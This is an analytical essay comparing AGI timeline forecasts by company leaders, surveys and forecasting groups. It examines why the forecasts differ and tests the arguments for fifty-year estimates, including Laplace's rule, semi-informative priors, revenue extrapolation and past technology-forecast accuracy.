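| Altman | August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
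| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence | About 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 |
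| Marcus | About June 2026 | AGI as Hassabis defined it in January | Not this decade |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that work | About 2035 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | HLMI; FAOL | Medians 2042; 2098 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 if before 2100, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |

Every company leader in the table gives a date before 2030, while the group forecasts have medians from 2030 to 2098. None of the individuals gives an estimate close to fifty years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, says only that AGI won't arrive this decade, so his forecast is consistent with either 2031 or 2076.

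### Where the differences come from

To measure one cause of disagreement, we need two forecasts that differ in that respect and little else. Few such pairs exist. These are the closest:

| Cause | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Metaculus, October 2026: "weakly general" and "first general" AI | 3 years |
| Definition | Superforecasters, 2022: "advanced AI" and Nick Bostrom affirming AGI | 17 years |
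| Question wording | ESPAI, December 2024: every task and every occupation | 56 years |
| Question wording | ESPAI, 2023: two ways of answering the HLMI question | 17 years |
| Who is asked | October 2022: Metaculus and tournament superforecasters | 20 years |
| Who is asked | LEAP, 2026: experts and superforecasters | 3 years |
| Assumed policy | No matched pair | Unknown |
| Self-accelerating research | Time-horizon trend at its present pace and at twice that pace | 1.5 years |

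These differences can't be added together, since they come from different groups and years.

Huang's date differs from everyone else's mostly because he defines AGI differently. Marcus says he shares the definition that Hassabis gave in January, so their dates differ because they disagree about how fast AI is improving or whether the missing abilities are within reach.

Wording has the largest measured effect. 80,000 Hours gives another example from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but respondents who estimated the chance of HLMI within twenty years, also by 2043, typically said 30%. HLMI can't be more likely, because a machine that can do every task can also do an AI researcher's tasks.

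The October 2022 comparison is the best evidence that the choice of forecasters matters. It probably understates the difference, because the Metaculus test was harder. But in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts, so being a superforecaster doesn't by itself lead to a late date. Interest in AI and recent news probably matter more.

Some of the groups also share members. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, was a leader of Samotsvety. When two forecasts of an early arrival agree, they may partly be the same person's opinion counted twice.

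Few forecasters publish separate dates with and without a slowdown, although policy could matter a great deal in the next few years. According to Wiblin, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have all said they want to be able to carry out a coordinated pause. A pause would probably delay AGI by about its own length. A five-year pause would move Hassabis's forecast from 2029 to 2034, and only a ban lasting almost half a century would move it to 2076.

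Belief in self-accelerating research has a small effect in the table because the comparison there starts from an already fast trend. The effect can be much larger among people who doubt the trend will lead to AGI. Wiblin describes a split between people in the industry who think superintelligence could arrive in 2028 and others who think it is 15, 20 or 25 years away. They disagree about how many skills AI needs before it can run its own research, and whether present training methods can supply them. They also disagree about how much faster a company would go if it replaced all its researchers with AI. It might only double its pace if computing power limits experiments, or it might go twenty times as fast.

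He also expects computing power to grow more slowly after about 2030, because AI companies will by then be buying a huge share of the world's chips and can't keep diverting them from other uses. If so, AGI either arrives soon or takes much longer, and a modest disagreement about the next few years can move the median by decades. The next table uses invented probabilities and assumes that AGI eventually arrives, with the probability remaining after 2030 spread evenly over the following 30 or 100 years.

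| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median if the rest is spread over 30 years | Median if the rest is spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Before 2031 | Before 2031 |
| 45% | 2033 | 2040 |
| 30% | 2039 | 2059 |
| 10% | 2044 | 2075 |

A fifty-year estimate requires more than doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 still has a median estimate of 2044 if they expect moderately slow progress afterwards. To have a median of 2075, they must also think a century of further work might be needed.

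### What forecasters stand to gain

Early forecast dates help AI companies raise money. OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and one forecast put its total losses before it becomes profitable at up to $143 billion, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026). Investors are more likely to cover such losses if they expect superintelligence in 2028 than in 2060. Huang sells chips to AI companies. Nathan Benaich (2026), who writes the *State of AI Report 2026*, has invested in companies that build and apply AI since 2013.

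The need for money is a weaker explanation than it was a few years ago, because the companies now have large revenues. Wiblin estimates that Anthropic sells its AI for more than twice what it costs to run, and he thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if present trends last another couple of years. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman also said he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against" his financial interest for the sake of safety, though such a promise is easy to make before he has to keep it.

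Experts can also have non-financial motives for the dates they give. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", so that governments and economists would prepare with more urgency. He was explaining his language and not his date, but a person who wants others to hurry also has a reason to mention the early end of a range.

Company leaders also see models before outsiders do. When Altman gave his August date, *TIME* had just watched 16 agents from OpenAI's forthcoming Astra models divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof. 80,000 Hours gives leaders some credit for this access and thinks they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though too optimistic. But seeing a model six months before its release helps mainly with forecasts for the next year or two, and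 much less with judging whether continual learning will take three years or thirty.

Critics have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect. Marcus has argued for more than two decades that systems like today's language models fail on problems unlike those they were trained on. AGI built from a scaled-up language model would discredit much of this work. He says a 2022 paper against scaling "basically got me excommunicated" from the field, R&D World reports. He also favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with older methods, and these hybrids would be more likely to attract research money if language models stalled.

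Marcus scores his predictions publicly, which limits how far he can shift his position. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions about 2025 were correct, and he has also ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. However, he grades himself, and correctly predicting that something won't happen next year is weak evidence about the next fifty years. Critics who give no final date have a further advantage, because they can't be proved wrong however long AGI takes to arrive.

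Selection may matter as much as incentives. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found or join a company trying to build it, so an early forecast could be why someone works there rather than a result of working there. Academics who expect a long wait have less reason to leave their universities. The two groups could therefore disagree even if everyone is sincere.

### Telling bias from information

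The timing of a single forecast can't show whether fundraising or technical progress prompted it. In May 2026, Hassabis was telling audiences to expect AGI around 2030. That same month, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, announced it had raised $2.1 billion, according to Exame. AI agents had also improved greatly since December. His earlier date could reflect the agents, the fundraising or neither. It would be more informative to compare many leaders' statements with when they raised money and when they first saw new models.

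A better test would give people with no shares in a company the same access to its unreleased models. If they then moved their dates close to those of the company's leaders, the leaders' dates would probably be based on real information. METR has come closest to this test, with eleven weeks at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier after reading the results, which suggests that insiders did know something. But METR measured the pace of improvement, not how much more improvement AGI would require.

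It would also help to find people with the same financial interest but no access. If investors and sales staff give the same dates as the researchers who use unreleased models every day, access has little effect on the dates. Former employees who have sold their shares offer another comparison. If their dates become later soon after the sale, while those of colleagues who stayed don't, money was probably affecting their judgement. Checking for selection would require dates that people gave before they joined.

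Forecasts about the coming year can be checked soonest. If insiders have useful knowledge, they should predict what the next models can do better than outsiders, but they should do no better on subjects where their access doesn't help, such as how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. If insiders' predictions are too early on both, optimism is the likelier explanation. Critics should answer the same questions, to see whether their errors are always in the direction of predicting too late.

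Both sides could also name in advance a result that would change their dates. A good choice would be another of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2027, that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. That would be continual learning, the first ability on Hassabis's list. If it happens, critics who think such learning is decades away should move their dates earlier. If it doesn't, Hassabis would have to explain why 2028 or 2029 is still realistic.

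## The evidence for fifty-year estimates

None of the experts quoted above puts AGI about fifty years away. Most arguments for a long wait were made for other purposes, such as showing that AGI won't arrive by 2043. Some imply dates centuries away and others give no date, so finding out whether any of them implies a wait of fifty years takes some arithmetic.

Two results from 2026 are useful checks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out, without instructions, how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score rose from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra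 had reached 97.6% on a corrected version.

### Seventy years without success

The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. After seventy years of failure, it seems reasonable to expect a long further wait. The rule of succession quantifies that intuition. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

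To apply it to AGI, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and assume that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of the first *n* failures gives the chance of *m* more:

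P(no AGI in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With *n* = 70, the chance of no AGI in the next fifty years is 71/121, so the chance that it arrives is 41%. The chance of no AGI falls to one half when *m* is *n* + 1, so the median wait is 71 years and the median date is 2097. In 2006 the rule did give a fifty-year estimate, with a median wait of 51 years and a median date of 2057, but each year without AGI moves the median date two years later.

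The weak point is the assumption about *p*. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that this assumption implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. After seventy years, using monthly trials would change the 41% by less than half a percentage point, but the high probability assigned to the first years of research still inflates the result.

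Davidson replaces the 50% with a starting chance of 1/N. If failures then lower the estimate in the same way as in Laplace's rule, the chance of no AGI in the next *m* years becomes (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1), and the median wait becomes N + n − 1 years. For a forecast made in 2026, the results are:

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance within fifty years of 2026 | Median wait |
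|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 41% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 30% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 23% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 12% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 4% | 1,069 years |

Davidson chose his central value, 1/300, by looking at comparable efforts. He lists 11 major successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes omits the failures, he thinks a conservative estimate for such an effort is a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak and would accept anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

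A year of work by a large field with powerful computers is a more serious attempt at AGI than a year in the 1960s, so calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in either the total work researchers have done or the computing power behind the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions put an unusually large number of trials in the years ahead. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts computing power.

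This kind of counting can produce a fifty-year median. Suppose that computing power has doubled 70 times since 1956 and now doubles 1.4 times a year (both figures are invented). By Laplace's rule, the median wait is another 71 doublings, or about fifty years. But 71 doublings would multiply computing power by more than 10²¹. Growth would surely slow long before then, which would push the median later.

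Davidson combined the different versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His median is therefore far more than fifty years away. Nearly all of that pessimism comes from the initial belief that AGI would probably take centuries, since the seventy years of failure lower a starting chance of 1/300 a year only to 1/370.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called it useless because AGI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson agrees that the trials are a simplification. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

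A bigger limitation is that the method leaves out the state of the technology. It gives the beliefs of someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only about the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and the continued absence of AGI. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but that person would count those months only as another half-year of failure, which under Laplace's rule makes the median date one year later. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term chances too high, since the best systems were so far from AGI, but by 2026 it probably makes them too low. His later model, which uses evidence of progress, can give a date as early as 2027.

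### How much of the distance AI has covered

An alternative is to ask specialists how far AI has come. Robin Hanson, an economist, worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with about twenty years' experience in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their branch had covered in that time. His own guess in 2012 was 5–10% for the area he knew best, methods based on probability, and he had noticed no acceleration.

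If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the remaining wait is 20 × (1 − f) / f years. Some of the answers he collected imply very long waits:

| Field | Expert and year | Share covered in twenty years | Further wait at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 years |
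| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 years |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at the current pace, and perhaps many centuries. At a constant pace, a fifty-year wait would require an answer of 29%. Nobody he lists gave an answer close to that, so the method yields fifty years only if progress speeds up. A field that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, and then doubled its progress in each later twenty-year period, would reach human level after about another 66 years. If its progress tripled each period, it would take about 45.

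Most of the experts had noticed no acceleration, but several of those Hanson asked between 2014 and 2016 had seen some, usually in the previous few years. Neural networks were replacing older methods during those years. The computing power behind the largest systems was also growing exponentially, which is a reason to doubt that a straight line through the past twenty years is a good guide to the next twenty.

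The answers on language now look the least accurate. At a steady pace, Cardie's 20% implied human-level ability in about 2093 and Kautz's 10% in about 2196. Language models now translate, summarise and converse well enough that few people would say the field has most of a century to go. Dollar's answer about grasping objects looks much better, since robots still struggle with ordinary household work. If an AI system must match people in every field, its arrival date depends on the field where progress is slowest.

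AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* notes that these answers are an imperfect guide to AGI, because people might call a system AGI while some fields still lag, or AGI might depend on fields that don't exist yet. Hanson's sample was also small, about 15 people, most of whom he happened to meet at events. Answers to the similar question in AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey pointed to only 19 more years.

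FrontierMath shows that extrapolating in a straight line can be badly wrong. Forecasters could learn almost nothing from the first 5% of the Tier 4 problems about the other 95%, which took fourteen months. A test score doesn't measure how much of the way to AGI has been covered, and mathematics may be unusually easy for AI because a computer can check many of the answers. Even so, a field can seem to have barely started shortly before it reaches its goal.

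According to AI Impacts, Hanson himself thinks people shouldn't believe AI researchers who forecast AGI in fifty years, because the answers change with the wording of the question and people are overconfident about distant, abstract events. He thinks a better reason to expect a long wait is that we don't know how much research is left. If progress comes in small steps and we can't tell how close we are, we are more likely to be somewhere in the middle than five years from the end.

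### Missing discoveries

Many researchers believe that today's methods lack something essential. Their strongest argument concerns learning. A new employee can pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples and some advice, while a language model needs vast amounts of text and then largely stops learning. Some researchers add that no amount of text or video can teach a system to act. In their view, a system that only observes learns which things tend to occur together, but it must intervene in the world to learn what causes what.

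Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Marcus that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has estimated a 75% chance that current approaches will fail.

The broadest evidence for such doubts comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power and data without a fundamentally new method.

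AAAI (2025) received 475 replies, 67% of them from people who worked mainly in universities and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. Only 31% chose AI with a physical body, for example. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views than the rest.

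The survey question contained no date, so someone who expects one more idea to lead to AGI within five years would give the same answer as someone who expects AGI in 2150. LeCun, for example, has said that human-level AI might take only about a decade with another design. The AAAI report's chapter on AI with a physical body found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance and suggested that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

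Russell's 75% can be turned into a date by adding an assumption about what happens after current methods fail. Suppose they have a 25% chance of producing AGI within the next decade, and otherwise AGI needs a new approach, on which people are already working. For AGI to have a 50% chance overall, the new approach must supply the other 25 points out of the 75, which means it must have a one-in-three chance of success by then. If its chance per year is constant, the overall median depends on its own median wait as follows:

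| Median wait for a successful new approach | Overall median wait for AGI |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 12 years |
| 50 years | 29 years |
| 85 years | 50 years |

So a person can think current methods will probably fail and still expect AGI in the 2030s. A fifty-year estimate also requires believing that the replacement is about half a century away. Neither the AAAI survey nor the critics' lists of missing abilities support that second belief. The field's recent history doesn't support it either, because discoveries of this size have come years rather than decades apart. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, the Transformer followed in 2017, and reasoning models in 2024. At about one such advance every five years, a fifty-year wait would mean that AGI requires about ten more, each of which could come only after the one before it.

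The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against the claim that present systems can't adapt to anything new, because the test's designers meant to measure that ability. However, Astra scored 99.9% with context-management software designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the standard set-up, so part of its success depends on the software around the model. Working out a game is also a much smaller achievement than learning a profession over months, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, a critic who in March 2025 named adaptation to unfamiliar problems as the missing discovery should now either shorten their estimate or name a different missing discovery.

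The result also doesn't clearly favour either side. If Astra depends on ideas that didn't exist in 2025, the 76% may have been right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, and the missing ideas arrived quickly.

### The last tasks and slow adoption

Full automation requires AI to do even the hardest task. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 equally large tasks and AI takes over half of the remaining ones every five years. After twenty years, AI does 94% of the work. It takes over the last task after about ten halvings, or fifty years. Someone who expects this could truthfully say that full automation is fifty years away and that most jobs will have changed beyond recognition in twenty.

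Physical work seems likely to be automated last. Robots must cope with cluttered rooms, fragile objects and people who get in the way, and companies have to build them one at a time, while a new language model can serve millions of users at once. Laws could also require human surgeons or judges long after machines performed better. Such laws wouldn't delay full automation of labour as AI Impacts defines it, because the definition concerns whether machines could do the work.

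Some office work is also hard to automate. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that researchers have mainly tried to predict automation with ever more elaborate tests, even though a test made of realistic tasks is still a poor guide to whole jobs. Wiblin describes some odd experiments that try to measure what the tests miss, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

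Some evidence suggests that AI won't keep failing at a remaining set of text-based tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations to test whether AI masters a few tasks at a time or improves at many together, and found mostly broad improvement. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. But the standard for success was "minimally sufficient quality", which is well below what many employers expect, and the study doesn't cover physical work.

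#### Erdil's revenue forecast

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for a slow transition. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about twenty years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. That median, about 2045, is late by the AI industry's standards but much earlier than a fifty-year estimate.

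He distrusts impressions of how clever AI has become and prefers to extrapolate revenue, because customers pay for useful work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He estimates the worldwide figure at $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing at the exponential rate of recent years, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding a roughly constant $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

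Erdil thinks the straight line is too pessimistic and expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. As a precedent for a slowdown, he cites internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

Newer figures allow a check. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. Over that year the company added about $50 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, two and a half times the amount in Erdil's straight line. It still needs 5.7 doublings to reach $20 trillion, and the date depends on how quickly growth slows:

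| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to $20 trillion from July 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2032 |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 22 | 2048 |
| 42% | 50 | 2076 |
| 50% (a straight line) | About 100 | 2120s |

This is the most natural way to reach a fifty-year estimate, since a fall of 42% isn't much larger than Erdil's 30% and industries do slow down. It also shows how little the data constrain the date. Revenue measures how much AI people buy, which could lag far behind what AI can do if firms adopt it slowly.

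Erdil supports his twenty-year estimate with a second calculation. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. In late 2024, all Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, roughly a two-thousandth of his estimate for all human brains. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, in twenty years spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. AI could do the work sooner if it used computing power much more efficiently than a brain does.

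He differs most from people with short timelines in expecting a shortage of experiments and real-world data to limit the feedback from automated AI research. He gave only about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold, for at least a few months at some point in the following decade, without a large increase in computing power. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't refute him, since that is far short of tenfold. But a doubled pace would shorten his twenty years if it spread to other companies and lasted.

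Erdil is a well-known sceptic of short timelines, but his closest estimate to fifty years is for AI's effect on the economy, not for the arrival of AGI. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, his colleague Matthew Barnett introduces him as having probably the most conservative timelines at Epoch AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers that discussion, reports that his median for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States was 30 to 35 years or more away, in 2055–2060.

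In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies must build products from it and reorganise their work around them, and in fields such as medicine they must first show that the products are safe. These steps are a good reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but not a reason to expect AGI itself to arrive late.

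### Multiplying the conditions

Another way to reach a distant date is to list everything that must go right. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so neither a brilliant but expensive system nor a cheap one with gaps in its abilities would count. They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded:

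| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
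| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

Critics objected that multiplying the steps' probabilities requires the steps to be independent. Cheap AI and massive chip production, for instance, tend to go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already allowed for this. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, whether or not the two are related. Their 46% estimate for chips is conditional on the previous steps succeeding, and without that condition it would be far lower.

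Their arithmetic is therefore valid, but it requires probabilities that people find very hard to estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The correct chance that all five succeed is 30%, because the first success is strong evidence that progress is fast and raises the chance of the second to 82%. A forecaster who raises it only to 60% will end up with a final estimate that is much too low. With ten steps, these errors can build up further.

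A list of steps also leaves out ways around them. AI that does only cognitive work doesn't need robots, and AI that learns slowly could be good enough if developers trained it once and copied it. Including these alternative routes can only raise the total probability.

The test scores of 2026 are evidence mainly about the first two steps. Even if both steps were now certain, which they aren't, the product would rise only to 1.7%. Also leaving out the step for robots, which brings the forecast closer to AGI as most people define it, raises the product to 2.8%. Most of the remaining pessimism comes from running costs and the supply of chips and power, and high scores in mathematics are little evidence about either. A better test would be whether AI can do a full range of jobs for under $25 an hour, and how quickly that price is falling.

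The 0.4% estimate is the chance of success within twenty years, so it doesn't support a fifty-year forecast in any case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set several of the probabilities low because twenty years is a short time to build factories and power stations. Those probabilities would be higher with thirty more years, but their calculation doesn't show by how much. A person could accept the 0.4% and still have a median of 2060, 2076 or 2200.

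### Which arguments lead to fifty years

Without a further assumption about the pace of progress, only the elapsed-time argument gives a median of about fifty years or more for AI that matches people at cognitive work. It gives such a long median because it leaves out everything researchers have learned about how AI is improving. Leaving that out was easier to defend in 2006, when there was less evidence, than it is after the results of 2026.

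The evidence for fifty-year estimates can still support a long tail. Someone who gives equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a forecast in which AGI is certain to arrive by 2050 would have a 63% chance of AGI by 2050. Their median would be before 2050, but they would keep a 29% chance that AGI arrives after 2076 or not at all. The possibility that AGI may need discoveries not yet made justifies a similar tail, since a trend can stop and nobody knows how long a replacement would take. Hanson's estimates add little support, because they assume a pace that has already proved wrong for language.

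The arguments about last tasks and slow adoption support a median of around fifty years for full automation of labour or its effects on the economy, but not for cognitive AGI. The list of conditions also concerns that kind of economic event, and it is better evidence against an early date than for any particular later one. To use any of these arguments for a fifty-year median for cognitive AGI, a forecaster would have to explain why progress will slow so much that task lengths double only about every 64 months.

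## How technology forecasts of ten years and more have turned out

The arguments for a fifty-year wait can't be tested until AGI arrives or 2076 passes. But people have been predicting technologies decades ahead for more than a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Predictions of fifty years

In 1901, after a disappointing season of glider trials, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He knew as much about flight as anyone, but the disappointing trials had apparently convinced him that the remaining problems were far harder than they were.

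In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

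Home computers had more than enough storage by 2000, but no program could play the game that well. In 2014, the organisers of a contest claimed success for Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. The pose helped excuse its poor English and ignorance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a clearer success in 2025, when judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games. Turing's date was 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which result counts. He wasn't forecasting AGI, though. In a 1952 radio discussion, he guessed that no machine would stand a chance for at least a hundred years if the interrogator could ask anything.

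In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years, and the median answer was 50, which meant 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys on this subject, the earliest from 1972.

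Few people would say that such a computer existed in 2022, so the fifty-year answer was too early, though it may still turn out to be a good forecast. Michie's respondents will have been wrong by only eight years if AGI arrives in November 2030, the current Metaculus median, but by 54 years if it arrives in 2076.

In 2006, participants at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the founding workshop of AI, voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". It is too early to judge either answer, but both would be wrong if AGI arrived before 2056.

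### Collections of forecasts

Wright's remark is famous because he was so wrong. People rarely repeat the forecast of an engineer who said "fifty years" and was right, so researchers can't use memorable examples to estimate how often such predictions fail. They can reduce this bias by collecting many forecasts from a chosen period or set of documents, including unremarkable ones.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than other people, and predictions that nothing would change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If that still holds, forecasts of how AI will change the economy deserve even less confidence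 than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The best-known collection of such forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published in 1967. It lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright later checked the list. Eight experts separately rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating in the top two grades, which Albright counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best rated, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

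Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, which would make them extremely overconfident. The book supports his reading, because it also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and gives them roughly even odds, within a factor of five. Even at the top of that range, these innovations would have an 83% chance, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main 100 even more likely.

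Accuracy also varied by field. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in any other field. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that extending past trends from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines. Electronics was the only area where progress beat the trend.

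The 80% figure for computing forecasts may not apply to AGI, even though AGI depends on computers. The best-rated of those forecasts concerned wider and cheaper use of machines that already existed, whereas AGI, like human hibernation, requires something nobody has yet done.

### How large the errors were

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) measured, in years, the errors in about 300 technology forecasts. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with quantitative and shorter-term forecasts doing better. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the data didn't show why.

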